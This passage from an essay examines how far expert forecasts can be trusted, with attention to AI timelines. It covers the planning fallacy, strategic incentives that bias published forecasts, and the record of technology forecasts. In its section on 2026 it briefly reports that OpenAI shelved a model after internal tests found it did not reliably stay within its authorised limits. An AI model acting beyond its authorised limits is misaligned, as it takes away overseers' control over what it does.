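It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting within their own specialties. One reader of Arb's review pointed out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Analysts also get little of the practice Kahneman and Klein require, because the US intelligence agencies don't systematically score their estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

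Secret information clearly helped US intelligence forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. US intelligence called the risk notable in early December 2021 and later very high, while users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February. This is only one case, but an insider should do well in cases like it, since preparations were under way and the invasion was less than three months off.

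There is also some evidence that people forecast best when they have both subject knowledge and forecasting experience. IFP describes a project on 217 questions about infectious disease in which experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. All the experts had volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues. Arb suspects that expertise helps more in machine learning than in politics, because predicting what the systems will do requires understanding them, but it is only 40% confident of this.

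### Forecasts over 25 years

Kahneman and Klein take Tetlock's 2005 results to mean that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They ask the reader how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

The long-range study's results are less gloomy. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a small group of forecasters about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score their answers. In both years he asked whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997 he also asked whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. He counted people as experts if the subject was central to their professional work.

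The experts had an average Brier score of 0.034 on nuclear weapons, against 0.057 for the others. Over 10 and 25 years they also beat a rule that always predicted no change, and even one that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The experts did about as well as the others on borders, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Errors grew about two and a half times faster with time on the border questions than on the nuclear ones.

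A likely reason is that a country can't build a bomb without reactors or centrifuges, trained staff and years of work. Someone who knows the technology can rule out most candidates and watch the rest. Changes to borders depend more on wars and the collapse of governments, and even people who have studied these for their whole career can't tell when the next one will come. So expertise seems to stay useful furthest ahead when progress towards the event is slow and physical, and follows known steps.

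The study also tested whether experts exaggerate the danger they study. They did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less than non-experts.

These results rest on few people and few events. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear experts, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Participants answered quickly, on a scale with nothing between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues present the work as a starting point for better studies. It is good evidence that useful long-range expertise exists, but we can't infer much from it about how common such expertise is.

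### Forecasting one's own work

Practitioners who predict their field's progress are partly predicting their own, and people systematically underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy.

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested how well people predict when they will finish their own work in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). Psychology students finishing their honours theses predicted that they needed about 34 more days on average. They took about 55, a slippage factor (time taken divided by time predicted) of about 1.6. Fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. Even when the students imagined everything going as badly as it could, they predicted an average of about 49 days.

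Across five studies, people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. They predicted by picturing the steps of their plan, and when they remembered earlier delays, they explained them away as one-off accidents. An observer who doesn't know the plan must rely on the earlier delays, which is one reason an outsider can predict a practitioner's finishing date better than the practitioner can.

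*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) tested experienced scientists running larger projects than a student's thesis. The researchers wrote to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 gave probabilities for three events in their own trial: a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, recruitment of the planned number of patients, and completion by the planned date. The researchers waited for the outcomes and compared the forecasts with base rates from other trials.

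| Event | Trials scored | Average forecast | How often it happened | Base rate from other trials | Investigators' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 48.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 54.0% | 0.38 |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 27.3% | 0.52 |

The investigators predicted results no better than someone who always says 50%, and they predicted recruitment and dates much worse than that person would. Someone who repeated the base rate without reading the trial plans would have scored 0.26 on recruitment and 0.14 on dates.

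Forecasters who are too optimistic can get a poor Brier score even if they know which trials are more likely to succeed. One way to test for that knowledge is to pair a trial that succeeded with one that failed and check how often the successful trial had received the higher forecast. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 76% for significant results, 64% for recruitment and 55% for dates. The investigators therefore had some idea which treatments would work, but almost none about which trials would finish on time. A listener can correct for general optimism by lowering every forecast, but this would not make the forecasts about dates informative.

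These figures call for caution because only one investigator in six replied and a trial that closed a day late counted as a miss. But the gap between 72% and 13% is too large for strict scoring to explain, since the trials behind the 27% base rate were scored by the same rule.

A field is more likely to reach a milestone on time than any one project is, because only one project has to succeed. Suppose five laboratories each have a 13% chance of meeting the same date. If their delays are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. In practice they share obstacles, such as a method that stops working for everyone, so the chance is between 13% and 50%. The listener should therefore correct fully for the planning fallacy when a laboratory head makes a prediction about her own next system, and correct less when she predicts what somebody in the field will achieve.

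### Who enters a field, and who is most certain

People choose their careers partly because of what they expect to happen. Suppose 100 students have read the same evidence about a technology, and their estimates of the chance that it will succeed within 20 years are spread evenly from 10% to 50%, with an average of 30%. If only those above 30% enter the field, their average is 40%, even though they know no more than the others. Those who stay eventually become experts, and outsiders may mistake their shared optimism for a result of their research.

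AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that selection of this kind made forecasts of human-level AI earlier by around two decades. Many forecasts then looked several decades ahead, so that figure can't be applied to a three-year forecast, but it's still plausible that selection makes forecasts earlier. Selection also makes agreement among practitioners less impressive, since they may have agreed before they had any expertise.

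Optimists who entered a field early because they believed in it may still be right, since they may have seen something that others missed. The record of the nuclear experts also shows that specialists don't always exaggerate their subject more than outsiders do. A useful test is whether people who entered the field as sceptics, or for unrelated reasons, have since moved towards the optimists' view, because their change of mind owes more to evidence than the early entrants' optimism does.

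Optimistic practitioners may still be less certain than the people who rely on their work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough" in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers and scientists who produced the knowledge were quite uncertain about it because they knew about the awkward tests and the assumptions. People outside the programme who distrusted it or favoured a rival technology were also highly uncertain. Uncertainty was lowest between these groups, among people who were committed to the missiles and relied on the results without producing them. MacKenzie drew the curve from historical research and interviews rather than measuring it.

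Clinical trials show a similar contrast between planners and the staff who carry out the plans. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* describes frustration with unrealistic recruitment targets, which put pressure mostly on the staff who have to find the patients. It also quotes Muench's Third Law, a rule of thumb that one should divide the number of promised patients by at least ten.

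Some heads of AI laboratories still read experimental results every day. Others see mainly summaries from people who want their projects to continue, which would put them near the bottom of MacKenzie's trough. If a chief executive is much more certain than the researchers who run the experiments, the listener should give the researchers' doubts more weight than their rank suggests. The researchers' certainty about dates still needs checking, because people who do the work are also prone to the planning fallacy.

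### Three kinds of inside knowledge in AI

"She has seen things we haven't" can refer to several kinds of knowledge, which lose their value at different rates. The ranges below are rough estimates of how long each keeps an insider ahead of a well-informed outsider.

Laboratory staff use a model before the public does, and these unreleased results help them forecast about three to nine months ahead. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The company released it in March 2023, so its staff had a lead of about seven months. An employee who predicts what public systems will do by next spring may be describing a model she already uses. She can still misjudge how a result will spread from her team to everyone else. Amodei had this kind of knowledge when he made his 90% forecast, and he still got the date wrong for his own company.

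Knowing a company's plans for computing power helps a forecaster for perhaps one to three years. The company has to order chips, secure electricity and put up buildings well before it can train a model in them, so its leaders know roughly how much computing power they will have. This resembles the nuclear case, where the steps were also slow and physical. Outsiders can follow some of it through company accounts, planning applications and satellite photographs, which reduces the insiders' advantage. To predict the date of a milestone, the researcher also needs to know how much ability a given amount of computing power produces. She may have a measured trend for scores on an established test, but for a milestone like "can run a research project unaided" she is mostly guessing.

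A researcher's judgement about which methods will work is useful for forecasts of about six to twelve months, and sometimes longer. She develops it through the quick experiments that satisfy Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, and it is most reliable for methods close to those she has already tried. She may know that a technique has failed in four laboratories that never published the failure, which can keep an outsider from expecting too much of it. Over several years, however, progress depends on methods that nobody has yet tested at full scale, and on obstacles that appear only after the present ones are gone. She has also probably staked her career on one approach, so a hedgehog, who reasons from one big idea, would make the worst errors in forecasts of this length.

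For a milestone six months away, all three kinds of knowledge give the researcher an advantage, so the listener has good reason to move a long way towards her forecast. At two years, her advantage is mainly that she knows the computing plans and has some sense of which methods are dead ends. At five years or more, she knows little about the date that a careful outsider could not. Her knowledge may still help her judge whether the milestone is possible at all, just as the investigators' knowledge helped them predict results more than schedules.

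### Questions to ask the expert

A listener can put some of these questions to the researcher directly, and can often answer the others from her interviews and published work.

- Is the forecast about her speciality or about the whole economy? Suppose she says there is a 60% chance that AI will be doing half of all office work in three years, and it turns out that she means it will be *able* to. If the listener thinks there is a 20% chance that firms would hand over the work in time, given that they could, his figure for the original claim is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. She has special knowledge about the 60%. About how firms behave, she may know no more than he does.
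- What does trend extrapolation give, and why does she differ from it? "We have found a way around the problem that was slowing everyone down" is a reason he can at least follow up. A general feeling that things are speeding up may already be in the trend.
- Does her reason depend on something unpublished, and which kind? She can often say that it is a test result or a building plan without revealing the details. If it is a test result and the milestone is four years away, it should move him very little.
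- Is she predicting her own project? If so, he should ask how long her last few projects took compared with the plan, and be wary if she has a special excuse for each delay.
- How many forecasts of this type has she made and then seen settled?
- Do the people who run the experiments agree with her, and are they as sure?
- What did she think before she entered the field? If her forecast has hardly changed in 15 years, either she was right early or the evidence has had little effect on her.
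- What probability would she give for one year, and for three? If she thinks the chance is 20% in each year that the milestone remains unreached, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If she says 20% for one year and 25% for three, she should be able to explain why the chance falls so sharply after the first year. People often fail to raise their figures enough as the period grows, and an expert who does so hasn't thought much about the date.

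## Incentives that bias public forecasts

An expert's public forecast may differ from what she believes, because the people who hear it can reward her for things other than accuracy. When she says 80% in an interview, her private figure might be 60% or 90%. Economists have worked out how particular rewards should distort a forecast, and have checked these predictions against the published forecasts of economists and stock analysts. Rewards can move a forecast towards or away from what everyone else expects, so a listener needs to know what the expert stands to gain before he can correct for the distortion.

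### When forecasters want to look well informed

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled two kinds of reward for forecasters in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006). One is a reputation for having good private information. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* why this reward doesn't encourage honesty, even though an honest forecast is the most accurate one a forecaster can give.

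In a hypothetical case, the public evidence, which everyone in the field has read, suggests that a milestone is 10 years away. A researcher's unpublished results, taken alone, suggest 6 years. She considers the two equally reliable, so her honest forecast is the average, 8 years.

1. Her audience assumes that she is honest. If she announces 8 years, they can work out that her own results pointed to 6.
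2. When the milestone arrives, they will compare its date with the 6, because they want to know how good her private information was.
3. She expects the milestone in 8 years, so she expects her results to look two years out.
4. If she announces 9 years instead, the audience will conclude that her results pointed to 8, which is where she expects the truth to be.

She therefore announces 9, which is closer to the consensus than her real opinion. This works only if her audience takes her at her word. Once people allow for the shading, they infer from a 9 that her results pointed to 6, which gives her a reason to shade further. In the model, any method of recovering her exact figure stops working once she adjusts to it. She can still credibly say that the milestone is nearer than people think, but not how much nearer, so an audience that allows for the shading gets a vague forecast instead of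 a biased one.

Experts on AI often predict a direction without giving a date. Anthropic, for example, has warned that self-designing systems could arrive before institutions are ready, but the warning doesn't include a date. A company can have many reasons to be vague.

A researcher gains little by shading a forecast towards the consensus when the public evidence behind that consensus is very weak. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested this in a laboratory experiment where evaluators checked people's reports against what happened. People reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory implies, though some of their behaviour didn't fit the theory. Forecasts about new technology might suffer less from shading than forecasts about next year's economic growth, because the consensus about new technology is usually weaker.

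### When only the best forecast wins

Ottaviani and Sørensen's other model is a contest. Only the forecasters who turn out to be right gain anything, and they share the prize. A forecaster's expected reward from naming a particular year is then

prize × probability that the year is right ÷ number of people who named it, including her.

Suppose the prize is publicity worth $120,000, and the consensus year for a milestone is 2030. The researcher has private evidence that the milestone will come sooner, and she thinks 2029 is the most likely year. She assigns a total probability of 10% to years not shown here.

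| Year she could name | Her honest probability | Other people naming it | Her expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 11 | 0.30 × $120,000 ÷ 12 = $3,000 |
| 2029 | 40% | 7 | 0.40 × $120,000 ÷ 8 = $6,000 |
| 2028 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 × $120,000 ÷ 2 = $12,000 |

An expert might publicly forecast 2028 even though she thinks 2029 is twice as likely. She exaggerates her difference from the consensus because she would get little credit for a correct forecast that many others also made.

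Other forecasters can do the same sum, and as some of them move to 2028 the reward for naming it falls. The exaggeration shrinks but doesn't disappear. Marinovic and colleagues write each forecast as a weighted average:

forecast = (1 − α) × consensus + α × private evidence

An honest forecaster gives her private evidence a weight of α = τ/(τ + ν), where τ is the precision of that evidence and ν is the precision of the public evidence (precision is one divided by the variance). In a pure contest where everyone forecasts strategically, α = [√(τ² + 4τν) − τ]/(2ν). If the private and public evidence are equally reliable, α rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. In the earlier case, with a consensus of 10 years and private results pointing to 6, she would announce about 7.5 years instead of 8.

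That distortion is small, but it is larger when the forecaster knows little. If her private evidence is a tenth as precise as the public evidence, α should be 0.09, but the contest raises it to 0.27, which puts her forecast three times as far from the consensus as an honest one would be. A bold forecast therefore deserves more suspicion when the forecaster has little inside knowledge.

Most experts care about both reputation and prizes, which bias their forecasts in opposite directions. The biases cancel only when the two incentives are balanced exactly. An observer who knew how much each incentive mattered to a forecaster could calculate what the forecaster believes, but in practice nobody knows this. Tests on stock analysts have given conflicting results about which bias is stronger, with some finding that analysts stay too close to the consensus and others that they stray too far from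 it.

Neither reward makes forecasts too early on average, because a forecaster with evidence for a late date would exaggerate in that direction. Explaining why a whole field might lean towards early dates requires a reward for moving the audience one way. A manager has such a reward when the company gains from investors expecting it to do well. Marinovic and colleagues treat this kind of reward as a separate case.

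### Economists who gain from publicity

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled a contest for publicity among forecasters who all have the same information. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%. If publicity is all that matters to them, 50 will forecast 2%, 30 will forecast 3% and 20 will forecast 1%, because this is the only split in which nobody would gain by switching. An outsider would think the forecasters disagreed about growth, even though they all hold the same beliefs about it.

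To test the idea, Laster and colleagues used *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that collects forecasts of US economic growth and holds an annual dinner for the previous year's most accurate forecaster. They note that the business press also celebrates winners but has good reason not to embarrass the worst performers, who might stop taking part. They expected independent forecasters, who sell their own advice, to want publicity most, and industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, to care more about accuracy.

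The data covered 1,197 forecasts made between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for forecasters at industrial corporations. Those at banks and securities firms fell in between. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus. Independent forecasters also had the largest errors. The forecasters who sought publicity didn't consistently predict higher or lower values than the others, which is more consistent with a contest for publicity than with promotion of a particular outlook.

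Straying from the consensus made forecasts less accurate. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four had beaten it in the first ten years, but none of those four did so in the next nine. Someone who followed the early winners over those nine years would have done worse than someone who used the average forecast.

Laster and colleagues also mention a simpler route to publicity, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card files in which journalists kept telephone numbers. A forecaster who always takes an extreme position becomes the person journalists call when they want that view, and doesn't have to be right. This should produce forecasters who always predict early dates or always predict late ones, whereas a contest rewards whichever side is less crowded. Many public forecasters of AI have each leaned the same way for years, which looks more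 like the Rolodex hypothesis than a contest, though they may just not have changed their minds.

A forecaster's career stage may also matter. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Owen Lamont studied *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, a sample that The University of Chicago Magazine puts at 118 economists and 15 economic models. He found that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. If forecasters cared only about accuracy, their age should not affect how far they stray from the consensus. Lamont took the pattern as a sign that reputation was affecting what they published.

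*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted this finding. It points out that the Philadelphia survey keeps its forecasters anonymous, while *Business Week* printed their names. I suspect established economists made bold forecasts only where they could get credit for them. If so, an anonymous survey of AI researchers is better evidence of what they believe than interviews with the same people.

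All these results could also arise because forecasters honestly overreact to what they know. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual forecasters typically respond too strongly to new information, which they attribute to the psychology of belief. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports similar errors among forecasters who don't call themselves professionals and presumably have less to gain from attention. Psychology alone doesn't explain why independent forecasters stray twice as far from the consensus as corporate ones, unless the two jobs attract different people. Whichever explanation is right, the listener can correct for the error by moving an outlying forecast some way back towards the consensus.

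### Analysts whose optimism paid

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, usually for brokerage houses, which earn commissions when clients trade. Many also have investment banks, which help companies sell shares. Optimistic forecasts help both businesses. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, asked whether the houses reward analysts for optimism.

"Analyzing the Analysts" (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed about 12,000 stock analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. It had no data on pay, so it counted a move to a prestigious house as a promotion and a move away from one as a demotion. It compared each analyst's accuracy over three years with that of others covering the same companies, and measured how often the analyst's forecasts were above their average.

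Accuracy helped analysts' careers, but so did optimism. The most accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a prestigious house, and the least accurate were about 62% more likely to move down to a lesser one. Among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. These are large relative changes, but few analysts moved in either direction. In a typical year only about 2% of analysts at lesser houses moved up, so a 90% increase would bring the figure to nearly 4%. About 7% of those at prestigious houses moved down, and optimism would reduce that to a little over 4%.

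When an analyst covered companies whose shares her own brokerage had helped to sell, inaccuracy harmed her career less and optimism helped it more, although the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. Inaccuracy also harmed analysts' careers less during the stock-market boom of 1996 to 2000 than it had before. Hong and Kubik recount how Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, who valued internet companies by traditional methods, and hired Henry Blodget, who was willing to accept the companies' own projections.

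If an employer gives the good jobs to optimists, its best-known forecasts will be biased toward optimism even if every analyst is sincere. The same could happen at an AI laboratory whose board chooses as chief executive the candidate with the most exciting view of the future. In that case, the chief executive's sincerity would not show that their forecasts are unbiased.

The direction of a bias can also change as the forecasted event approaches. *Career concerns of banking analysts* found that when analysts forecast the earnings of banks that might one day employ them, their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic. High expectations help a bank for most of the year, but just before it reports its earnings, low expectations are easier to beat. The analysts whose forecasts followed this pattern most strongly were more likely to move to a bank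 with a better reputation.

### What technology leaders gain from early dates

The head of an AI laboratory has more at stake than an analyst does, because she usually owns part of the company whose progress she is forecasting. Forecasting an early date can help her in several ways.

Investors pay for what a company may earn later, so a milestone in two years is worth more to them than the same milestone in ten. A loss-making laboratory that needs money for chips every year would struggle to raise it if it told investors that the important advances were decades away. Forecasts of early progress also attract recruits, since an ambitious researcher wants to be there when the milestone is reached and may accept shares instead of salary if she believes it is close.

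Selling to customers gives companies reason to be bold about where the field is going but careful about their own next product. A firm that expects AI to write most code within a year will want to start using it now, so Amodei's 90% forecast was also good advertising for Anthropic's coding tools. But a customer who expects a much better model next spring might put off buying the current one.

The forecast that best helps a company with governments depends on what the company wants. "Powerful AI is two years away and a rival country may get there first" is an argument for subsidies and light rules. The same date, combined with a warning about danger, is an argument for licences and safety tests, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Listeners can learn something about a company leader's motives if she gives different dates to different audiences, but her motives are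 harder to infer if she gives everyone the same date.

Forecasts also help people act together. Sociologists such as Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who work in the sociology of expectations, describe how promises about new technologies turn into requirements. Researchers promise a technology to win support. Funders and companies then make plans that depend on it, the researchers have to deliver, and rivals join in for fear of being left behind. Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast about the number of components on a chip came to work like this. Chip makers and their suppliers used it as a timetable, partly because each expected the others to keep to it.

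A leader may use a forecast almost as a goal, picking a date because it will make people hurry. The date that does this best is probably earlier than the one she expects. When a milestone depends mostly on building data centres, a widely believed forecast can still be a reason to expect it sooner, because the forecast attracts money. It is a much weaker reason when the milestone depends on a discovery.

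### Reasons to sound cautious

Other incentives push forecasts later. An academic who predicts human-level AI within three years risks ridicule from the colleagues who review her papers and grant applications, and they will remember the prediction if it fails. If she predicts 30 years and it happens in ten, many of her colleagues will have made the same mistake. This resembles the reputation model, in which forecasters lean towards what their audience already expects.

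Young experts probably feel the most pressure to avoid bold forecasts. Hong and Kubik cite their earlier work with Amit Solomon, which found that young analysts made fewer bold forecasts than older ones and were more likely to leave the profession after making them. A doctoral student who privately expects very fast progress may therefore be less willing to say so publicly than a famous professor who expects the same.

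Academics have reasons to predict later dates and company leaders have reasons to predict earlier ones, so the two groups may disagree less in private than in public. If a professor says 20 years and a chief executive says three, their real opinions could be 15 and five. A listener shouldn't assume the professor's figure is unbiased just because she has no shares to sell.

Company leaders become more cautious about some forecasts when they prepare a stock-market listing. In the United States, a company and its directors can be liable for misleading statements in the documents for its first public sale of shares. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by companies that are already listed, but as enacted, it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The company must also describe the main risks to its business. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to delete definite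 dates and add warnings, so a chief executive who stops giving dates at this point hasn't necessarily changed her mind.

### The dispute over laboratory leaders' motives in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems) "is starting to happen across the industry". He also asked for a slower pace, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". At the time, AI companies including OpenAI were preparing stock-market listings.

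On one reading, this was promotion. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and investors may notice mainly the power. An agreed slowdown would let the leading companies keep their positions while spending less on competition, and rules written around their existing safety work would burden newcomers more. Most of what Amodei asked for also depended on other companies and governments, so Anthropic gave up little by asking. A sceptic could add that warnings are useful to a company about to list its shares, because investors who lose money will find it harder to claim they weren't warned.

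The leaders may instead have been speaking against their own interest. Courts sometimes give more weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, on the theory that people don't usually invent such things. A slower pace would delay the products that are supposed to justify the companies' valuations. Talk of danger makes investigations and strict laws more likely and may frighten customers. A chief executive who wanted only a high share price could have promised fast progress and said nothing about slowing down.

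However, a slowdown that applied to everyone might cost a leading company some revenue and still improve its position against its rivals. If so, companies that are behind should object. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported, but Musk, who also runs a competitor, sided with Amodei. A leader who privately expected progress to stall would also lose little from a slowdown, and could later blame it for missed milestones. A request to slow down therefore doesn't prove that the speaker expects fast progress, even if it sounds sincere.

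The forecasts may still be right despite these incentives. A company has the same motive to praise its drug whether or not the drug works. A listener who knows the motive can judge in which direction a statement is likely to err and how much weight to give it. If he decides that a leader would have forecast rapid progress whatever she believed, he should return to the estimate he held before hearing her. He has no reason to go lower, as people do when they treat hype as a sign that nothing is coming.

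Private forecasts would be the most useful evidence for separating the two readings, because a promoter should be more optimistic in public than in private. In 2002 New York's attorney general released emails in which Blodget had privately disparaged internet shares that Merrill Lynch was recommending to the public. For the laboratories, the equivalent would be internal plans, board papers or messages that come out in a lawsuit. If a company budgets for a milestone in five years while its chief executive says two, the listener should use the budget's date. If the private dates are as early as the public ones, the listener need not worry about deliberate exaggeration, though the leaders could still be mistaken.

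Spending is easier to observe but harder to interpret. Vast orders for chips suggest that a company expects its models to improve, but strong demand for its present models would justify many of the same orders. A company reveals more when it gives up money. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision is weaker evidence than it looks that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, because a serious accident just before a stock market listing could have cost the company more than the delay.

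Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence on whether it uses safety mainly for publicity. It let outside evaluators in without waiting for others to do the same. But in February, Semafor reported, it had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A company might do that because it used safety mainly for publicity, or because it sincerely thought that pausing alone would only hand the lead to someone else.

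Employees who leave without their shares provide better evidence of sincerity, since they no longer profit from the company's success. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares became his to keep, so his warning is hard to read as an advertisement for the company. However, people who resign in alarm are bound to be more alarmed than those who stay, and they formed their views in the same offices as the leaders. Employees who leave because they think the company is exaggerating its progress have less reason to announce it, so the listener may never learn how many there are.

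Coxon's warning was also about danger, and so were most of the sacrifices on the laboratories' side. Someone can sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone and have no good idea whether the next milestone is two years away or eight. I think this evidence makes it unlikely that the leaders' statements in 2026 were purely promotional. It gives much weaker support to any particular date, because even a sincere leader bases a date on the doubtful kinds of judgement described earlier.

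Agreement from people with no stake would help more with the dates, if they reached their view independently. Academics who repeat a company's charts add little. Better evidence comes from forecasters whose income depends on accuracy and from industry critics who have changed their minds, though most of them can't see unreleased results. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could see those results. If the companies let these evaluators publish their own estimates and don't pay them in shares, listeners can compare a leader's forecast with one from someone who knows many of the same facts and has less reason to exaggerate.

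## How expert forecasts of technology outside AI have turned out

Even a listener who knows that a laboratory head gains from predicting early dates needs a base rate for how often such predictions prove right. He can look for one in the record of other technologies. Published success rates range from about 10% to almost 90%, but researchers have defined success in very different ways, so he has to know what each figure measures before he uses it.

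### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of research at the Hudson Institute. They listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the century ended. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight judges from industry and universities grade each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant that it might still happen, and a 4 or 5 meant that it was wrong or baffling. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

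Forecasts of widespread business use of computers and of satellite broadcasts received at home got some of the best grades. Forecasts of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives got the worst.

Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for single items, but Luke Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the exercise for a charitable funder, roughly inferred them. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. This implies that they gave each of the 100 items on the main list more than an 83% chance. If they had given every item 90%, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or about 0.45, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

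The 45% is a rough figure because a forecast could pass even when half the panel thought it hadn't happened yet, as when four judges gave it a 1 and the other four gave it a 3. Nobody in 1967 asked other informed people about the same 100 items, so we can't tell whether 45% was a good result for that list.

According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), Albright's panel found about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because by 1967 its performance had been rising and its costs falling for years, so forecasters could extend an existing trend.

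### Whether it will happen, and when

The largest collections of scored technology forecasts come from work for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting tools. The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of BryceTech, scored the forecasts in two rounds. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports the results of the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes that might affect accuracy, including the type of technology and the kind of publication. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference.

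Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003, and a two-year forecast had to be within about seven months. By this rule, they report, about 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at longer horizons. The rate was about the same for one to five years as for six to ten.

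For the second round, in 2012, the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. They judged 2,092 of these specific enough to assess but could verify only 1,055, according to a summary by New Space Economy, a trade publication. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. The analysts also tried and failed to build a model to predict which forecasts would succeed.

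Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods predicted the timing better. The two methods weren't applied to the same list of events, so the experts may have picked safer ones. Still, the finding fits the record of the clinical-trial investigators, who predicted results better than completion dates, and is another reason to check an expert's date against a trend.

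A later study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), shows how badly a panel of experts can predict dates. It scored forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, on subjects that also included population, energy and the economy. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and verified 435 of them. Under the same 30% rule, 152 of the verified forecasts (35%) had succeeded.

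| Method | Verified forecasts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from one study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran at the RAND Corporation in 1964. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The 16% therefore describes one panel rather than experts in general.

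Mullins's figures don't show that experts beat guessing, though she concludes that every method did. Experts succeeded 17% of the time after she removed outliers, compared with her estimate of 21% for random dates. Her test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and checked whether the data ruled that out. The 58 expert forecasts didn't rule it out, but with so small a sample, the test could easily have missed a method that was worse than chance.

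Another Delphi panel did better. In 1981 its members considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

### Missing early and missing late

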